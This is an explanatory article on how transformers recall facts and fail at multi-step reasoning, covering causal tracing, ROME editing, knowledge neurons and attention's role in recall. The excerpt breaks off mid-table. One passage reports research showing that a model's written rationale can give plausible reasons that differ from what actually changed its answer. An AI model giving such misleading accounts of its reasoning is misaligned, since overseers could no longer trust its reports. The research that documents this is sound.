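# How a language model recalls a fact, and why it sometimes gets stuck on a multi-step math problem

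## What a transformer computes and how researchers look inside it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all such models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Given the words "The Colosseum is in the country of", a competent model puts most of its probability on "Italy". Training adjusted the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its predictions matched a large body of text, and the fact about the Colosseum is stored somewhere in those weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find where such facts are stored and which steps the network takes to get from prompt to answer. They also study failures, such as a model that knows two facts but can't combine them, or one that repeats the same sentence over and over instead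 of finishing a math problem. Their detailed findings come mostly from small open models, because outsiders cannot inspect the internals of the strongest systems of 2026.

### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input text to a prediction of the next token. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. "The" and "country" are one token each, while a rarer name like "Colosseum" may be several. GPT-2 XL, a heavily studied model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It stores a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers, for each token in the vocabulary, so the prompt becomes a row of vectors, one per token.

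From there on each position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Every one of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers reads from it and adds something to it. If x is the vector at one position as it enters a layer, the layer does two things in turn:

x′ = x + (output of the attention heads)

x″ = x′ + (output of the MLP layer)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. Because layers add rather than overwrite, whatever layer 5 writes is still there for layer 30 to read, unless a layer in between adds a vector that cancels it.

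An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It computes a query vector from the current position, and a key vector and a value vector from every position up to and including that one. The dot product of the query and each key measures how well they match. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the current position's stream. In the Colosseum prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last token, "of", whose vector starts with no information about Rome. Information about the Colosseum can reach that position only through attention.

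The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each position separately. In GPT-2 XL, it expands the vector to 6,400 numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by a matrix to get back to 1,600 numbers. Each of the 6,400 units, or neurons, responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds its own fixed vector to the output, scaled by how strongly it responds. MLP layers are therefore a natural place to look for stored facts, because neurons that respond to "Colosseum" could add a vector associated with Italy.

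After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at "of" by an output matrix, which yields one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities, with a setting T called the temperature:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the logit for "Italy" is 2 higher than the logit for "France". At temperature T = 1, "Italy" is about 7.4 times as likely as "France". It is about 2.7 times as likely at T = 2 and about 55 times at T = 0.5, so a higher temperature makes the choice more random. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same text always gets the same continuation. With either method, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again for the next one.

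### Induction heads

A model can sometimes take an answer from the text it is given. After "The Colosseum is in Italy. The Colosseum is in", it can produce "Italy" by continuing the pattern, with no stored knowledge of Rome. The attention heads that do this are called induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them by a test on repeated random tokens, in which an induction head raises the probability of [B] after the sequence [A][B] … [A]. Because the tokens are random, the result cannot come from a fact about the pair stored during training.

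The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. At the position of B, an early head reads the previous token and writes into B's residual stream a record that A came first. At the second A, a head in a later layer matches A against such records, finds the one at B, and copies B forward. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares this to indirect addressing in a computer, since one head stores a label in a reserved part of the residual stream and a later head uses that label for retrieval. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that a single layer is not enough because B and the second A initially share no information, so the early head has to supply some before the later head has anything to match. That paper uses a minimal transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLP layers.

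The procedure is general. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the circuit completes "Michael" with "Jordan" because the pair occurred earlier in the text, not because it stores an association between those two words.

It is less clear how much of a large model's behaviour depends on induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) recounts that the first evidence came from attention-only models of one to three layers. Induction heads appeared during training as the models got better at using earlier text. Researchers measured this improvement by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th, and removing the heads made the measure worse. The same paper compares induction heads with a rival explanation, "function vector" heads, which compactly encode the task demonstrated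 by a prompt's examples. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the original evidence for large models as primarily behavioural.

### Reading the vectors

Reading a vector is easier than changing one, but it provides weaker evidence of what the model computes. The simplest reading tool, the logit lens, takes a vector from the residual stream at, say, layer 30, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's final output step to it directly. This is possible because the residual stream has the same width at every layer. If "Italy" gets the highest score, the vector at layer 30 already points towards "Italy" in the format that the output step uses, but this doesn't show whether the later layers use that information. Finding no recognizable answer is even less informative, because middle layers may hold the same information in a different format. A refinement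 called the Jacobian lens tries to correct for this by approximating what the remaining layers would do to the vector.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from the model's internal vectors, such as the continent on which a landmark stands. It can detect information in formats that the logit lens misses. High accuracy shows that a simple classifier can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. For example, suppose a network receives two numbers, a and b, keeps both in one vector (a, b), and outputs a. A probe for b on that vector will score 100%, even though changing b never changes the output. Real residual streams also carry a lot of information about each token that a given prediction doesn't need. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, that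 correlational evidence in general establishes only that information is present, and that an intervention is needed to establish that it drives the answer.

### Changing the computation

Ablation is the bluntest intervention. Researchers remove a component or a direction in the residual stream, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many texts, and measure what the model can no longer do. If removing one MLP layer makes "Italy" drop out of the predictions, the model needed that layer for this prompt, but it may need it for almost every other prompt too. Replacing a signal with zeros can also cause failures that have little to do with the Colosseum, so careful researchers also remove random components of the same size and test the model on unrelated tasks. If nothing changes after an ablation, the component may still matter in the intact model, because a second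 component may have made up for its loss.

Attention knockout is more targeted than removing a whole head. It leaves the head in place and stops one position from attending to another by setting that attention weight to zero. If a researcher stops "of" from attending to "Colosseum" in layers 20 to 30 and the model no longer predicts "Italy", then the answer depends on information that passed from "Colosseum" to "of" in those layers. The experiment doesn't show what that information was.

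*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) compares the two methods. In Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, blocking only the induction pattern in 1% of the induction heads hurt performance about as much as deleting those heads, so the heads contributed mainly through that pattern. In InternLM2-20B, the two results were within 4.1% of each other, but the gap widened at 3% of the heads, where blocking the pattern did more damage than deleting the heads. A head that reads from the wrong places can hurt performance more than having no head at all, so the size of an effect depends partly on how the researcher disables the head. Still, these experiments provide causal evidence in mid-sized models, which is considerably stronger than evidence from behaviour alone.

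Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run of the model with the corresponding vector from another run. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" and saves the vector at the last token of the landmark's name in some layer. The researcher then runs the same prompt about the Colosseum and puts the saved vector in the corresponding place. If the answer switches from "Italy" to "France", the vector contains enough information to determine the answer, given everything else in the Colosseum run. Repeating the swap for every layer and position shows where the decisive information is. This is stronger evidence than ablation provides because the output changes to a specific, predicted alternative, which general damage would be unlikely to produce. However, the saved vector holds everything the model has assembled about the Eiffel Tower, including Paris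 and ironwork, and the swap doesn't show which part changed the answer or how the model built it.

Researchers use sparse features to split a model's vectors into parts that are easier to interpret. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Many of these entries, called features, have a recognisable meaning, such as "Italian landmark". An attribution graph traces, for one prompt, how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the final logit. It gives a more complete picture of a mechanism than any other tool, but it isn't automatically better evidence than a patching experiment, because it covers only one prompt and describes a substitute for the model that reproduces the real vectors with some error. The graph is a detailed hypothesis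 until researchers test it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model. If the output changes as expected from the graph, the proposed mechanism has causal support.

### Why depth is a limit, and how writing gets round it

Each forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, however hard the next token is to predict. Information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If a 48-layer model computes at layer 40 that Dallas is in Texas, only layers 41 to 48 can use that result, at that position or any later one. When each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, it must therefore happen in a later layer, and a long enough calculation needs more layers than the model has.

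Merrill and Sabharwal, whose work Pan and colleagues cite, showed that a standard transformer without written intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of fixed depth can solve however long the input gets. Determining whether two points in an arbitrary graph are connected appears to lie outside this class, though that depends on conjectures that complexity theorists believe but have not proved. The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it can't tell us whether a particular 48-layer model can manage three steps or seven. That question requires experiments, and those that Pan and colleagues review find that some multi-step tasks need a minimum number of layers.

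A model can overcome this limit by writing out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Once the model has written "Dallas is in Texas", the token "Texas" is part of the input, so the next forward pass can use it in all 48 layers. If each of n written tokens depends on the one before, the calculation can run through up to 48 × n layers in sequence. In theory, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, provided the length of its chain of thought can grow polynomially with the size of the problem.

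Pan and colleagues also describe components that do this. Cabannes and colleagues (2024) identified "iteration heads", attention heads that read the interim results the model has already written. When the model writes "Step 5", for example, the head attends to "Step 4". Consistent with this, Sprague and colleagues (2025) found in a meta-analysis of 20 benchmarks that chain of thought gives large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and small or negative ones elsewhere. Looking up the Colosseum's country takes only one retrieval, so writing out steps adds little.

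However, models could still solve some complex tasks when Pfau and colleagues (2024) replaced the written steps with rows of dots. The dots provide more positions on which to compute in parallel. The survey's interpretation, that they add computational depth, seems too generous because a dot feeds no result back to the bottom layer. The written steps also need not match what happens inside the model. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that reordering multiple-choice options could change a model's answer while the written rationale gave other, plausible-sounding reasons.

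A reasoning model is a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers can make one with less compute through distillation, in which they train a smaller model, the student, to reproduce many solutions written by a large reasoning model, the teacher. Many of the small open reasoning models available for study were made this way, so an odd behavior in one of them may come from the copying rather than from reasoning training in general.

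### Three different ways to be stuck

"Getting stuck" on a problem can refer to different kinds of failure. In one kind, the model computes an intermediate result too late. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model has to identify Texas before it can identify Austin. If it identifies Texas in too late a layer, the layers that could have used that result have already run. According to the survey, Biran and colleagues (2024) traced many failures on such questions to a late first step, and corrected some of them by copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one.

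A model can also compute a step wrongly. For example, it might drop the carry and write 36 + 59 = 85, then correctly double 85 to get 170, which is the wrong final answer. The error comes from the addition, not from computing a result too late, so extra layers or extra text help only if the model goes back and redoes the sum.

The written reasoning can also loop, with the model repeating the same text or step without moving on. Each forward pass may be working normally, since after forty copies of a sentence, a forty-first is the most likely continuation. The problem is in the cycle of writing and rereading, which decoding settings affect.

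These failures need different remedies. Writing out "Texas" fixes the problem when the model computes that intermediate result too late to use it, but doesn't by itself fix a dropped carry. If the model is stuck in a loop, allowing it more text only lets it repeat itself for longer.

### What the strongest models can do

The best AI systems can now do much harder mathematics than these failures suggest. About five years ago, OpenAI's researchers celebrated a model that scored 55% on grade-school word problems, while a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%, as Mint recounts in *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. FrontierMath, a test maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, has a top tier of 43 exceptionally difficult problems, and the hardest questions in the test take a specialist several days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of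 97.6% on that tier and calls it saturated. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He produced it with the company's model Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four machine checks of his own found no errors, though mathematicians do not yet understand how the proof works. AI systems still differ widely in mathematical ability. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research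 mathematics, gave five systems ten problems: GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven, software that calls Astra repeatedly and checks its work solved nine, and a system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved none. The models that researchers have studied component by component are also mostly open, and far smaller than Kimi K3.

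## Locating a stored fact in GPT-2 XL

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the part of the network that supplies this answer and then tried to overwrite it. They introduced causal tracing, which finds internal vectors that matter to an answer, and Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one fact by changing one weight matrix. Researchers still use both methods. The paper concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network store the facts, and this became the standard account of recall. That account now needs qualifying because ROME also works in layers where causal tracing finds little, and some newer models show a different pattern.

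### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which the second run uses a damaged copy of the same prompt. It takes three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save the vector at every token position in every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model loses most of its information about which landmark the sentence names, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
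3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put one saved vector back, at one position in one layer, and let the network continue from there.

They repeat the third run for each position and layer, so a ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model needs 480 restorations. The score for each vector is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P("Seattle" with noise and one vector restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

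A large effect means that this one vector contains enough information about the Space Needle to restore much of the correct answer's probability, even though the noise remains elsewhere.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The noise they added had three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, and they averaged the results over ten noise samples per prompt. The correct token's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones, so a restoration could recover about 18.6 percentage points.

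Two places in the network had large effects. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The tokenizer splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so for this prompt the important vector is at "le", several words before the answer. Restoring the vector at the last subject token in layer 15, counting from zero, recovered 8.7 points on average, or nearly half of the loss. The paper's appendix puts the restored probability at 15.0%, which implies a recovery of only about 6.5 points, so the size of the effect is less certain than its location.

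Some facts also differ from the average. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi". In both names, the last word is generic and the first word identifies the company.

To separate the MLP layers from attention, Meng and colleagues restored only the output of one or the other. Restoring a single MLP layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at once. The effect was largest, at 6.6 points, for layers 13 to 22. Restoring attention at the same token had an effect of only 1.6 points. Attention had a larger effect at the last token of the prompt, with a peak around layer 32. These results suggest that a band of MLP layers builds up the answer together, rather than a single layer storing the fact.

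The researchers also tested whether the MLP layers add information to the vector or only pass along what it already contains. They restored a clean vector at the last subject token but froze the MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring a vector from one of the lowest layers then no longer helped, while vectors from higher layers kept most of their effect. Freezing attention produced no such change. The simplest explanation is that a low-layer vector identifies the Space Needle, and the middle MLP layers use that to produce information about it, including its city. At "le" the model has no access to the rest of the sentence, so the output of these layers can't depend on which attribute is needed. Meng and colleagues proposed that the layers retrieve several properties of the subject, which attention in higher layers later copies to the end of the prompt.

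### An MLP layer as a key-value memory

Why would an MLP layer be able to do this? Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had already pointed out that its arithmetic resembles a lookup. If x is the incoming vector, K and V are the layer's two weight matrices and f is its nonlinear function, then, leaving out constant terms,

MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

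Each row of K is a key, the pattern that one neuron responds to, and the corresponding row of V is a value, the vector that neuron adds to the output. Many keys match an input to some degree, and the layer returns a weighted sum of their values, whereas a dictionary lookup returns a single entry.

Geva and colleagues tested this idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 of the model's 65,536 keys, collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as text ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers more often responded to topics, such as television shows.

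The values were harder to interpret. The researchers applied the model's output step directly to each value and compared its top token with the word that followed the key's strongest example. In the lower ten layers the two almost never matched. In the upper layers they matched up to 3.5% of the time, against 0.0004% for a random guess, so most values still didn't name the next word by themselves. A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value. The experiment supports the lookup analogy for text patterns in general, but it doesn't show that one neuron stores the Space Needle's location.

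### Deriving a one-fact edit

In ROME, Meng and colleagues used a slightly different version of the analogy, treating the activity of all 6,400 neurons in a layer, at the last subject token, as a single key k. Multiplying k by the layer's second matrix, W, gives the value Wk. To change the fact, ROME replaces W with a matrix that gives a different value for this key while changing the values for other keys as little as possible.

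Suppose the layer already stores many pairs, with the keys as columns of a matrix K and the values as columns of a matrix V. (These are not the weight matrices of the previous formula.) ROME assumes that training has made WK as close to V as possible, measured by total squared error. Such a W satisfies

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The edited matrix Ŵ should keep that error as small as it can while also satisfying Ŵk\* = v\*, where k\* is the key for the Space Needle and v\* is the new value. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint. Introducing a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers and setting the derivative to zero gives

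Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for K Kᵀ, leaves

(Ŵ − W) C = Λ k\*ᵀ

so that

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

To find Λ, multiply both sides by k\* and require the result to be v\*:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

The numerator is the difference between the value we want and the value the layer currently returns. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. C is the covariance of the keys (without subtracting their mean), which Meng and colleagues estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text.

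A two-dimensional example shows the edit at work. Let the first number in the output support "Seattle" and the second support "Paris", and take

W = [3 1; 1 1], k\* = (1, 1), v\* = (2, 4), C = I

where the semicolon separates the rows of W and I is the identity matrix. Before the edit,

Wk\* = (3 + 1, 1 + 1) = (4, 2)

and "Seattle" wins. The gap is v\* − Wk\* = (−2, 2). Because C is the identity, the denominator is just k\*ᵀk\* = 2, so Λ = (−1, 1). The edit therefore adds [−1 −1; 1 1] to W:

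Ŵ = [2 0; 2 2]

Ŵk\* = (2 + 0, 2 + 2) = (2, 4)

The matrix now returns exactly the new value, and "Paris" wins. A key at right angles to k\*, such as (1, −1), is unaffected because the old and new matrices both return (2, 0). But suppose another building in Seattle has the key (1, 0), which partly overlaps with k\*. Its output changes from (3, 1) to (2, 2), so "Seattle" no longer leads there either. This spillover is the main danger of editing. In a real model C is not the identity, and the factor C⁻¹ reduces the spillover by directing the change away from directions that many stored keys share.

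For a real edit, ROME computes k\* by placing the subject after each of 50 short random texts and averaging the resulting keys. It finds v\* by optimizing for an MLP output at the last subject token that makes the model predict "Paris". The optimization also penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the landmark as the same kind of thing.

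Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a new dataset of false statements. On 7,500 of them, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 100.0% of the time for the original wording and 96.4% of the time for paraphrases. For prompts about similar subjects, it still gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training, here on the single new statement) changed the target fact just as reliably, but the score on similar subjects dropped to 40.4%.

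A simple word swap wouldn't explain the changes in the generated text. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, while the field it gave for the physicist Robert Millikan did not change. Fifteen volunteers judged the text generated after ROME edits to be more consistent with the inserted facts, but somewhat less fluent, than text generated after a constrained form of fine-tuning.

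### Where an edit works and where the fact is

Averaged over many facts, edits generalized best at the last subject token and in about the 18th layer, inside the band found by tracing. This seems to confirm the tracing, but the averages could agree even if tracing an individual fact gives no information about where to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for individual facts.

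One study tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, on 652 facts that it completes correctly. For each fact, the study measured the tracing effect at a layer and how far a ROME edit at that layer moved the model towards the new answer. If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best where tracing locates that fact. But at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, weakly negative instead of positive, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

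A regression led to the same conclusion. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success by itself, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also got the same result for paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, which are harder tests, and when they repeated the analysis on GPT-2 XL. They then tried erasing or strengthening a fact instead of replacing it, as well as an edit that forces the right answer from a noised prompt, which closely imitates the tracing procedure. Across all these problems and four editing methods, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation.

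The high success rate is a problem for the original argument. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20 of GPT-J, yet an edit at layer 6 changed them. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers contribute. This is plausible because each layer adds to the same vector, the residual stream, and a strong enough addition can outweigh the rest. If so, a successful edit at layer 6 doesn't show that the old fact was stored there.

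Meng and colleagues had partly anticipated this in the 2022 paper, where they conjectured that a model could store any fact equally well in any of the middle MLP layers. That would explain why edits work in several of those layers, but not why they work in layer 1 or layer 25. Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of MLP outputs at the last subject token, and they note that ROME works better at that token than at others. They object to using tracing to choose the layer for an edit, or using the edit to validate the tracing.

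I think the evidence that GPT-2 XL stores facts in its MLP layers comes from the restoration and freezing experiments, because ROME shows only that such layers can hold a new fact.

In practice, researchers have also moved away from causal tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, skips it and edits the layer that a standard software package selects by default.

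### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues (2022) made the bolder claim that a fact depends on a small set of MLP neurons, typically two to five, which they called knowledge neurons. To find them, they raised each neuron's activity in small steps from zero to its normal level and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded at each step. Setting the top-scoring neurons to zero made the right answer less likely and left the probabilities of other tokens mostly unchanged.

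In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, they found one neuron that responded to the plural determiners "these" and "those". Suppressing it made plural words less likely in general, including "several" and "both", which the search had not used. It also affected "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but doesn't have to. The neuron therefore seems to track which words tend to occur together and to follow the grammatical rule only approximately.

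More importantly, the effect was too weak to control the model's choice. Suppressing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's grammatical predictions. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues (2023) in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Meng and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer in 28.7% of cases after a knowledge-neuron edit, compared with 22.2% without an edit. These neurons contribute to the answer, but the network can usually produce it without them.

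ROME did much better on this basic test, with success rates above 96%, so Niu and colleagues gave it harder tests. They changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL, and the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But it still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights store "token expression patterns", which they distinguish from knowledge.

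Meng and colleagues had already stated that ROME's edits work in one direction only, and that reversing a fact takes a second edit. The derivation above also predicts the failure with synonyms. ROME writes a value for one key, so if "tooth pain" produces a sufficiently different key, the edit won't affect it. These failures show that ROME changes one way of retrieving a fact and leaves others intact. The original fact could still be stored in the MLP layers. But the failures do count against saying that the edit changes what the model knows, since a person who believed that Rome was Canada's capital would say so whether asked for Canada's capital or for the country whose capital is Rome.

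Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, revise the thesis because they consider it too rigid to assign each fact to a fixed set of neurons. They propose "query localization", in which the neurons depend on the question, and treat the original thesis as a simplified case. They report 39 sets of experiments and an improved editing method based on the new assumption. Their revision concedes much of the criticism, because if the neurons used for a fact vary with the question, the fact has no single location.

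Edits can also change facts they weren't meant to. According to *Precise Localization of Memories*, an anonymous conference submission, methods that choose their target by causal tracing often respond to a change of subject but not to a change of relation. An edit to the Space Needle's city might then affect the model's answers to other questions about the Space Needle. This may be because ROME takes the key from the end of the subject, before the model has read the relation.

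### Other model families

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-style models released from 2019 to 2022. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 facts that the models completed correctly. The models came from the GPT family, Meta's LLaMA, Alibaba's Qwen, and DeepSeek. The DeepSeek models aren't really a separate architecture, because DeepSeek made them by distilling its large reasoning model into existing Qwen and LLaMA networks.

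In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring the early MLP layers at the last subject token had the largest effect, consistent with the 2022 result. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, restoring early attention had a larger effect. Each distilled model showed the same pattern as the network it started from.

A second experiment supported the same conclusion. Choe and colleagues set the output of attention or of the MLP to zero at the last subject token, five layers at a time, and counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions were words related to the subject. In Qwen, the count fell sharply when they zeroed early attention, so they conclude that Qwen stores a substantial part of its facts in early attention layers.

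That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a third experiment gave a different result. Here they restored a clean vector and then put back the corrupted output of either attention or the MLP in the layer where that component's effect was most concentrated. The percentages show how much of the restoration's benefit disappeared:

| Model | MLP corrupted | Attention corrupted |
|---|---|---|
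| GPT-2 XL | 69.5% | 31.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.6% | 8.3% |
| Qwen-1.5B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 83.6% | −0.1% |

On this test, the MLP layers matter far more than attention in every model, and Qwen depends on attention less than GPT-2 XL does. Choe and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the test, since information may get around a blocked attention layer by another path. Another explanation is that early attention in Qwen may prepare a vector that the MLP layers use to look up the fact. Removing attention would then ruin the lookup even if the facts were in the MLP weights. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that early attention plays a larger part in Qwen than the 2022 account allowed for.

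The division between families also has exceptions. GPT-2 Large showed a strong effect of early attention, as did LLaMA-3.2-3B when the researchers blocked its early attention. One distilled Qwen model gave inconsistent results. Meng and colleagues had also noticed more early attention in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters.

Nobody has yet explained the differences. Choe and colleagues suspected that attention was joining the fragments of long names, but the pattern remained when they used only single-token subjects. They also compared MLP width, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none of these consistently separated the models that rely on early attention from those that don't.

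## Following a fact from the subject to the answer

The information that causal tracing finds at the end of the Colosseum's name still has to reach "of", and the model has to select the country rather than the city or the building material. Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced this route in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Later studies have refined their account, and some disagree with it about where in the network the model shifts from representing the subject to representing the answer.

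### Three steps

Geva and colleagues describe recall as three steps:

1. In the lower and middle layers, MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token.
2. Attention brings information about the relation, such as "in the country of", to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last token read the subject's vector and extract the attribute that the prompt asks for.

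"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" used attention knockout to find the order in which information about the subject and the relation reaches the last token. For each model, it took about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly, and stopped the last token from attending to the subject. Information blocked in one layer could still cross in the next, so the paper blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 20%. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in lower layers. The relation therefore reaches the last token before the subject's information does, whichever the prompt names first. The method can miss some of the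 subject's information, because words after the subject may have picked it up in layers below the blocked ones.

The researchers applied the logit lens at the last subject token to see what the subject's vector contains, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Leaving out common words, they counted how many of these appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's input vectors in GPT-2 XL. For Iron Man, the top tokens at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so this enriched vector is more like a collection of loose associations than a list of facts.

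Most of the enrichment came from MLP layers. Setting ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at that token reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. This may not hold for every model family, since Choe and colleagues found that early attention plays a larger role in Qwen.

For the third step, the researchers decoded what attention added at the last token. In 68.2% of prompts, the top token of this addition matched the model's final answer in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The attention figure fell to 30.2% when the last token could not attend to the subject. The attention heads do more than copy the most prominent item in the subject's vector, because the right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average when the researchers decoded that vector directly. Replacing the enriched vector with the subject's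 vectors from lower layers reduced extraction by up to 50%, so extraction also depends on the enrichment.

The attention heads themselves seem to store some of the knowledge. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer, even without the enrichment. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. This complicates the view that MLP layers store the facts and attention only moves them.

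In nearly a third of the prompts, no attention layer had the answer as its top token. The model still got these prompts right, so the answer must have come from somewhere else or from several weaker contributions.

### Adding up partial answers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue that weaker contributions are the normal case. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Because the layers only add to the residual stream and the output step is approximately linear, the logit for "Italy" is a sum with one term for each component:

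logit("Italy") ≈ u · c₁ + u · c₂ + u · c₃ + …

Here u is the output vector for "Italy" and each c is what one attention head or MLP layer added at "of". An attention head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so the researchers could also split each head's term into a part from "Colosseum" and a part from "country of".

A head counts as a subject head if the subject contributes, on average, more than ten times as much as the relation to the correct answer's logit. Subject heads raise the logits of the Colosseum's attributes whatever the relation is. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, a subject head still raises "basketball". For relation heads, the ratio is reversed, and they raise many countries largely regardless of which landmark is in the prompt. Mixed heads read from both the subject and the relation, and favour the correct answer. The MLP layers at the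 last token also raise many countries, without favouring the correct one.

The following logits are illustrative, not measurements, but they show how these contributions combine:

| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
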